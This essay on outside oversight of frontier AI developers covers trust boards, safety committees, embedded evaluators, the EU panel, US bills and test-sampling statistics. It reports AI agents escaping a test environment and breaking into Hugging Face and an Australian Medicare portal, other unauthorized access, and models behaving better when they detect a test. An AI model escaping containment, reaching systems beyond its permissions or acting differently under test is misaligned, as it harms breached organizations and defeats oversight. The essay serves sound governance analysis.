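Anthropic lets outsiders elect some of its directors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. Anthropic says the directors they chose became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, bringing it to seven members.

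Anthropic calls the trust "independent," and its members have no financial stake in the company, but it is still part of the company's governance. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and executives on the benefits and risks of AI, but it does not list testing models among their duties. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had chosen.

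The trustees may also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are acceptably safe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not requested one for the August 2026 report and that they should next time. The trust has changed who sits on the board, but there is no public sign that it has changed a decision about a model.

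### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over releases. It is a board committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so its members are directors rather than outside advisers. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs it.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions, several of which protect the committee. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee under the nonprofit and gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter cannot join the company's board but may observe all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Delaware's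 conditions require that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

That last condition addresses a weakness. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the two boards were nearly identical apart from Kolter. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, but most of its members also help direct the company they would be overruling. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, questioned whether the committee's four members at the time had the "intestinal fortitude" to use this power.

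Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and had held up other models by requesting more data. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reported the testimony in a September 2026 update but could not establish when or why the committee had acted. The testimony is still the best evidence that any board in this section has delayed a frontier model.

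In the same update, the group questioned whether the committee could do its job. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are all part-time. OpenAI had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

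On September 9, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). If he stays off the company's board, the appointment meets Delaware's condition about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, a disclaimer much like the one New York's council received. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

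OpenAI does have outside advisers on a narrower subject, how products such as ChatGPT affect people's emotional health. It formed the eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council cannot block a product. There is no public sign that OpenAI has disbanded the council. OpenAI does not appear to publish the council's collective advice, so its influence is hard to trace.

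### Testing models and reviewing risk reports

For years, outside review of frontier AI mostly meant testing a model shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that three private groups and the US and UK government AI safety institutes had tested early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI included the findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant." OpenAI says outside teams also tested GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. The arrangement was voluntary, and neither institute could stop a release.

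Such tests leave out much of what determines the risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, points out that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. A tester who can only send questions to a model learns little about that.

A review of a risk report can go further, because the company shares the evidence behind its argument. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, has published several such reviews. In October 2025 it described its review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download (METR, 2025). OpenAI published which of METR's recommendations it had applied and why. The builders of New York's court risk tool never published this for their council's recommendations.

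OpenAI also asked METR to remove one passage before publication. The passage compared a confidential draft with the published paper to discuss how OpenAI had followed up on METR's advice that it give clear criteria for its risk thresholds. METR removed the passage and wrote that its conclusions had not changed, but the deletion left the public with less evidence of whether the review had made a difference.

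Later that month METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models "very low but not negligible." Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026 METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had supplied the second version on March 3. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of another Anthropic report covering the risk of models automating AI research. METR again published an original and an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

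These exchanges suggest that METR's reviews led Anthropic to revise its reports, but they do not show that the reviews led it to change a model or postpone a release. A company can repair a weak safety argument by finding better evidence or by writing more carefully, but only better evidence should provide much reassurance.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their organizations. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

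The companies' own policies leave them room to avoid such reviews. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current policy has it publish a risk report every three to six months but promises only to "work towards a practice of" public outside review. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, provides for outside evaluations. However, a second policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input," according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI thus put the weaker wording in the policy with more legal weight, since breaking it can bring penalties under California law.

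### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required."

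The group could not tell whether anyone had informed the Safety and Security Committee of these earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. The group wants OpenAI to publish how and when it told the committee's members, because the committee has the power to halt a model but cannot do so in time if nobody reports the problem.

Outside investigators arrived after the event. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. In that time they could prepare a published account of what the models had done, but could hardly examine the company's decisions over the preceding months.

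By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The total is hard to interpret because outsiders do not know how many cases OpenAI left out or how often its agents ran without trouble, and because a company that discloses more will look worse than one that discloses less. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

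In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." OpenAI's three-month delay left the government unable to check for itself whether the harm was minor.

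### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies called for "pacing" the development of AI. As a first step, they promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research is an evaluation company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

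#### METR at Anthropic

METR had already started work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August 12 and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

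METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible reason in a field where a published technique can spread quickly, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

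METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that METR's work at Anthropic had added to concern about AI systems building their successors, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. METR could not order anything, so such public pressure was the main effect it could hope for.

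#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced its own pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement and the evaluators' own.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
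| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing what happens inside the models | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior work | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

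*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a few models, records of earlier tests, and the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can redact confidential information. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's time. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

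Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a model, will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

Apollo faces a different restriction. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

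Critics said OpenAI had not kept chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

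OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak with more employees. Mowshowitz thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge but was still worth having, since nobody had forced OpenAI to accept it. He was less impressed by the Goodfire arrangement, which he compared to contract work. That part of the pilot is hard to call independent oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

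The six-week pilot is also much shorter than outside experts had recommended. GovAI wanted continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Even good terms may not help if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had previously encouraged them to draw on independent safety organizations. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives one side of a dispute and cannot establish whether the dismissals were justified, but the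 fear it describes would make an outside evaluator's interviews less useful either way.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has set up an outside panel by law. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to advise its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. The Commission's regulation required it to choose the experts by objective criteria after a public call for applications.

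The panel advises on how to evaluate models and which ones pose systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Its most distinctive tool is the "qualified alert," a formal warning to the AI Office about such a risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists among its tasks. The panel cannot fine a company or withdraw a model, but it advises the Commission, which can demand information from developers and restrict a model's sale. By contrast, OpenAI's and Anthropic's outside evaluators mostly report to the companies and to the public.

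Members sign a declaration of confidentiality, which may limit what they can publish. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which matter because the experts come from a small field. The Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI. Both know more about frontier companies than most academics could. Their organizations also depend on those companies for access, which might make them reluctant to raise an alert against one.

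On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on whether people can still monitor how models reason, and on AI that improves itself. No qualified alert appears to have become public, and it is too early to say whether the panel has changed how the AI Office treats any model.

### Rules for evaluators in Congress

American evaluators have no comparable place in federal law. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would set standards and licensing requirements for the evaluators.

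In October Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would also require outside evaluation, but evaluators would not need a license. They would register with the Commerce Department and could be paid by the company they were checking, as long as a favorable finding did not earn them more. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

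The licensing question matters because companies would choose their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. A rule against paying for a particular result would not prevent this, since an evaluator who finds few problems is more likely to be hired again. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would also bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators.

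Under the Anthropic draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a model, even after an evaluator's warning. It would have to persuade the court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might cause, but does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

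One reason to involve a court is that an official who could block models alone might use that power to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim suggests that Anthropic wrote the draft with its own recent treatment by the executive branch in mind. But a court could review a block soon after an official ordered it, which would protect companies without leaving a dangerous model in use during the litigation. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and with ways to handle containment failures and the automation of AI research.

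Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's, so the rules Congress chose for evaluators would largely replace the states' own. After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. It also suggested later proposals would address some of the other objections. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

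## Which lessons from the courts carry over to frontier AI

Neither Congress nor the AI companies have settled what outside reviewers of frontier models should be able to see or do. The court tools offer about eight years of experience with the same questions. But much of that experience comes from one city's council and one short scoring rule, so each lesson needs checking against the ways frontier AI differs.

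### A public score and a secret model

Anyone can look up the Release Assessment's eight factors, their points and the thresholds in a short guide from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, and the points have not changed since 2019. Developers of the leading frontier models keep the weights secret, and even someone who had them could not work out what a model would do just by reading them. Developers also keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

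The worst failures of an AI agent are also harder to measure than missed court dates. Missed court dates are common, and the courts record them. A failure such as breaking into a hospital's computers is rare, and it may take weeks for anyone to notice. A missed court date also does limited harm, so a city can release people and count how many miss court, but nobody should measure the rate of catastrophic AI failures by letting them happen.

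### How many tests a rare failure takes

In the 2014 records that Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York used, 13.0% of released people missed a court date. Suppose a reviewer estimates that rate from 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.13 × 0.87/1,000), or about 0.0106. The estimate will fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 percentage points, of the true rate about 95% of the time.

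Now suppose an AI agent fails seriously once in every 10,000 runs. Each run has a 0.9999 chance of going well, so *n* runs all go well with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the reviewer needs that probability to be 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once, the reviewer needs about 30,000 runs, or roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates 299 runs for a failure rate of 1% and credits the statistics to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With only 1,000 runs, the reviewer would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 failure. Measuring its rate to within about 16% of the true value, the precision of the court estimate, would take roughly 1.5 million runs.

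Both calculations assume that the cases or runs are independent, share one underlying rate and resemble the ones the reviewer cares about. They also assume that the reviewer recognizes every failure. A random sample of court cases comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but tests of AI agents often don't. If a reviewer ran 300 tasks 100 times each, and the agent nearly always did the same thing on the same task, the 30,000 runs would provide little more evidence than 300 runs. The chance of catching the failure would drop to about 3%. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, and more runs of the same test would not fix that.

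Skilled testers can learn much more from each attempt. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary test prompts used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. These success rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured them for a real attack. Still, a board should probably seek good testers and better access before it asks for more runs.

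### Definitions before launch

The New York council had its clearest influence before launch, when it advised on how to code race, and it may also have helped shape the court form. Early advice on definitions should be at least as useful in AI, because every failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule raises the measured rate of harm even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent opens a file it has no permission to read and then closes it. Testers need to decide whether that counts as a failure before they know which answer makes the company look better. Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results.

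But a frontier model has no single launch day, so a board that advised on definitions and then left would miss failures that nobody had thought to define. A less flattering explanation for what happened in New York is that the partnership may have accepted the advice on race coding because it gave up nothing by doing so and nobody's score changed.

Both points are fair, but they are reasons to keep the board on longer, and early advice would still be worth having. Some companies do not commit even to early advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 25% for outside vetting of its test protocols. The company sought this vetting only "as deemed appropriate," and the evaluation suggested requiring it.

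### Who chooses the threshold

In New York, the choice of thresholds raised the number of ROR recommendations far more than the new model did. The data could be used to estimate how many missed court dates to expect at each threshold, but not to determine how many the city should accept. AI companies make the same kind of choice when they decide how much risk would keep them from releasing a model.

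| Failure rate the company will tolerate | Test runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at that rate | Expected failures in a million real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

A statistician can fill in this table, but statistics alone can't determine which row is right, because that depends on what the failure does and whom it harms. A hundred deleted drafts might be tolerable even though a hundred break-ins would not be.

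The comparison with New York is weaker here because the city could project the effect of each threshold from records of a million past cases. Many AI thresholds instead concern abilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and no comparable records link a test score to the number of people harmed. Setting these thresholds therefore relies more on technical judgment, which a public vote would not improve.

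An expert who calls a risk acceptable is choosing for the people exposed to it, and poor data make that choice harder to check. A board could estimate the consequences of several thresholds and say how uncertain its estimates are. It would then be better for a regulator or legislature to choose the threshold than for the board or the company to do so.

### Keeping a record of the advice

The partners in the New York project never published most of the council's requests. The Justice Department's list of changes to PATTERN and OpenAI's response to METR on gpt-oss are much better evidence that advice mattered. The New York council may still have influenced the project a good deal through conversation, but without records, nobody can learn which kinds of board work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider problem, that few resources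 for evaluating AI offer evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

A company could object that advisers speak more freely in private and that a detailed record might help rivals or attackers. It could address both concerns by publishing only the subject of each recommendation and whether it complied, and giving the details to its directors and regulators. A company might also encourage easy recommendations so that it can report accepting them, which is a harder problem. Publishing the refusals would help, because one serious refusal would stand out in a long list of trivial changes.

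### When people set the advice aside

New York City judges often departed from the tool's ROR recommendations, especially in violent felony cases. Goh and colleagues did not think judges should follow every recommendation, because a judge may know something the tool cannot capture. Managers at an AI company and the engineers who run its tests can also set safety advice aside. OpenAI staff did something similar before the Hugging Face break-in, when they advised that a suspicious test could continue.

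This lesson carries over less well than the others. Judges are independent officials, and the law requires them to consider facts that the tool leaves out. A company can order its staff to follow a rule or build the rule into software, for example by blocking an agent's internet access until a second person approves it. Such a control gives staff less discretion than a judge has when handed the tool's results on paper.

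Someone at the company can usually switch the control off, though, and the temptation to do so is probably strongest just before a release. A board should therefore check what people do as well as what the policy requires. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff about how they actually make decisions. It would also help to track how often staff override a safeguard and whether they give a written reason.

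### Figures with no expiry date

CJA promised to update the appearance rates on the court form "once sufficient data accumulates," but the original rates stayed there for more than six years.

A shortage of cases cannot explain the whole delay. For people with scores of 9 to 11, the new rate is 15 percentage points below the old one. A sample of 200 finished cases is enough to detect that gap, since its margin of error is about 7 points. About 4% of people had these scores in 2014. If that share held, the roughly 84,000 arraignments a year that Goh and colleagues studied would have included more than 3,000 such people. Judges did not release all of them, and cases take months to finish. But if the gap was already that large, CJA could probably have found it within a year or two of the courts' reopening.

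Leading AI companies usually publish safety results with each major model, so their figures are unlikely to stay in use for six years. But those results describe only the version tested. Brundage and colleagues say that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them, and propose that every audit finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of those conditions changes.

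A strict expiry rule might have left New York's judges without appearance rates for part of the pandemic, and it might subject an AI company to a new review after every small software fix. The charter or contract would have to list the changes that trigger expiry, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on what those should be.

### Terms for a board charter

Outside evaluation of AI has wide support in principle. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption." The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry group, also sees value in them, but only "where appropriate." It is harder to agree on the terms. The draft terms below follow from the court record and the sampling calculation, and the last one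 would make the board more than an advisory council.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Appointment | A regulator, university or other outside body chooses the members. They disclose any money, shares or joint work that connects them to the company. |
| Fixed term | Members start before testing begins and serve for three years, including at least one year after a release. The company cannot remove them except for misconduct. |
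| Data access | The board may examine models (including internal ones), test records, incident reports and safety decisions, and may question staff. The company must explain any refusal in writing. |
| Right to publish | The board publishes its findings, any dissents and a list of what it could not examine. The company may correct errors and remove secrets, but not conclusions. |
| Duty to reply | The company answers every recommendation in public within 30 days, with reasons. |
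| Halt | The company pauses a model when an event or test result listed in the charter occurs. A regulator or safety committee decides within 14 days whether the company may resume. |

#### Appointment and term

Outside appointment takes longer and can leave the board with members who know less about the company. Strict conflict-of-interest rules also shrink an already small pool of candidates, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar the leader of an audit from directly holding shares in the audited company, but would let other participants hold shares if they disclosed them. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

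A fixed term would have kept New York's council in place when the first court results came in, but it costs more, and people who work with a company for three years may grow friendly with it. Staggered terms that the company cannot renew would reduce that risk, though the board would lose experience each time a member left.

#### Access and leaks

Evaluators often get too little time to use the access they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read the output. At the middle level, they see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it, and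 at the highest, they can examine the whole model and retrain it. The lowest level might be enough for a minor update, but a board should ask for more access to a much more capable model.

Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. An evaluator can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Evaluators may also test a version without safeguards, which a thief could use for cyberattacks. Even an honest reviewer who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that companies can manage the risk with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and legal penalties. These measures take staff time, which companies may not have in the weeks before a release.

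The Brundage team loosely estimates that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper one might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. Leading developers can afford this, but smaller companies may struggle to.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In practice, the board would publish that it could not confirm the company's safety claim. This gives the company a reason to cooperate without giving the board a legal power to search.

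#### Publishing and replying

A right to publish protects members from having their names attached to conclusions they reject. But publishing could expose a security weakness before the company has fixed it, and lawyers may argue for weeks about what counts as a secret. The charter could set a deadline for redactions and send disputes to an independent mediator.

The duty to reply is less demanding. It mainly takes staff time, though a company can satisfy it with empty answers. New York's council is not known to have received even an empty answer. The deadline should allow exceptions for advice that needs new experiments, as long as the company says when it will finish them.

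#### The trigger for a halt

Some triggers should be events, such as an agent entering another organization's computers without permission. Others could be test results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for deciding when a developer has tested an agent enough. It builds on the 1953 Good–Turing estimator, which can estimate the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure. If 1,000 runs turned up 12 types that occurred only once each, that chance is roughly 12 in 1,000.

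The new method gives an upper limit on that chance instead of a single estimate, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary limit, a developer who kept testing until it looked low enough would sometimes stop too early. A charter could require testing to continue until the limit fell below, say, 1 in 1,000.

The basic version of the method assumes that runs are independent and drawn from real use. It also treats every new type of failure alike, so a broken web page counts as much as a break-in. A board would need a separate rule for severe failures.

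Strict rules will also stop some good models. Suppose a company had to pause after any serious failure in 30,000 test runs. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs would trigger a pause 95% of the time, as intended. But a model that fails a tenth as often would still trigger one 26% of the time. If the company instead did about 47,500 runs and paused only after a second failure, it would catch the worse model just as often and stop the safer one only about 8% of the time. Few boards would want to overlook even one failure, though, if it was severe enough.

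A false alarm could delay a useful product, hold up a security fix or cut off customers who rely on the model. The draft therefore has a pause with a deadline for a decision, rather than a ban. But a regulator with few technical staff might approve a model just because the deadline was near.

#### Borrowed legitimacy

A charter like this could make borrowed legitimacy worse, because a board with real powers gives a company more credibility than a board without them. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. In the basic kind of AI audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment.

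New York's council had only a no-endorsement statement in an appendix. An AI board could do better by stating on the first page of every report what it could not have detected, alongside any dissents. Members should also be free to resign and explain why. A company that mainly wanted to use the members' names would probably object to these terms, so members should find out whether it objects before they agree to serve.
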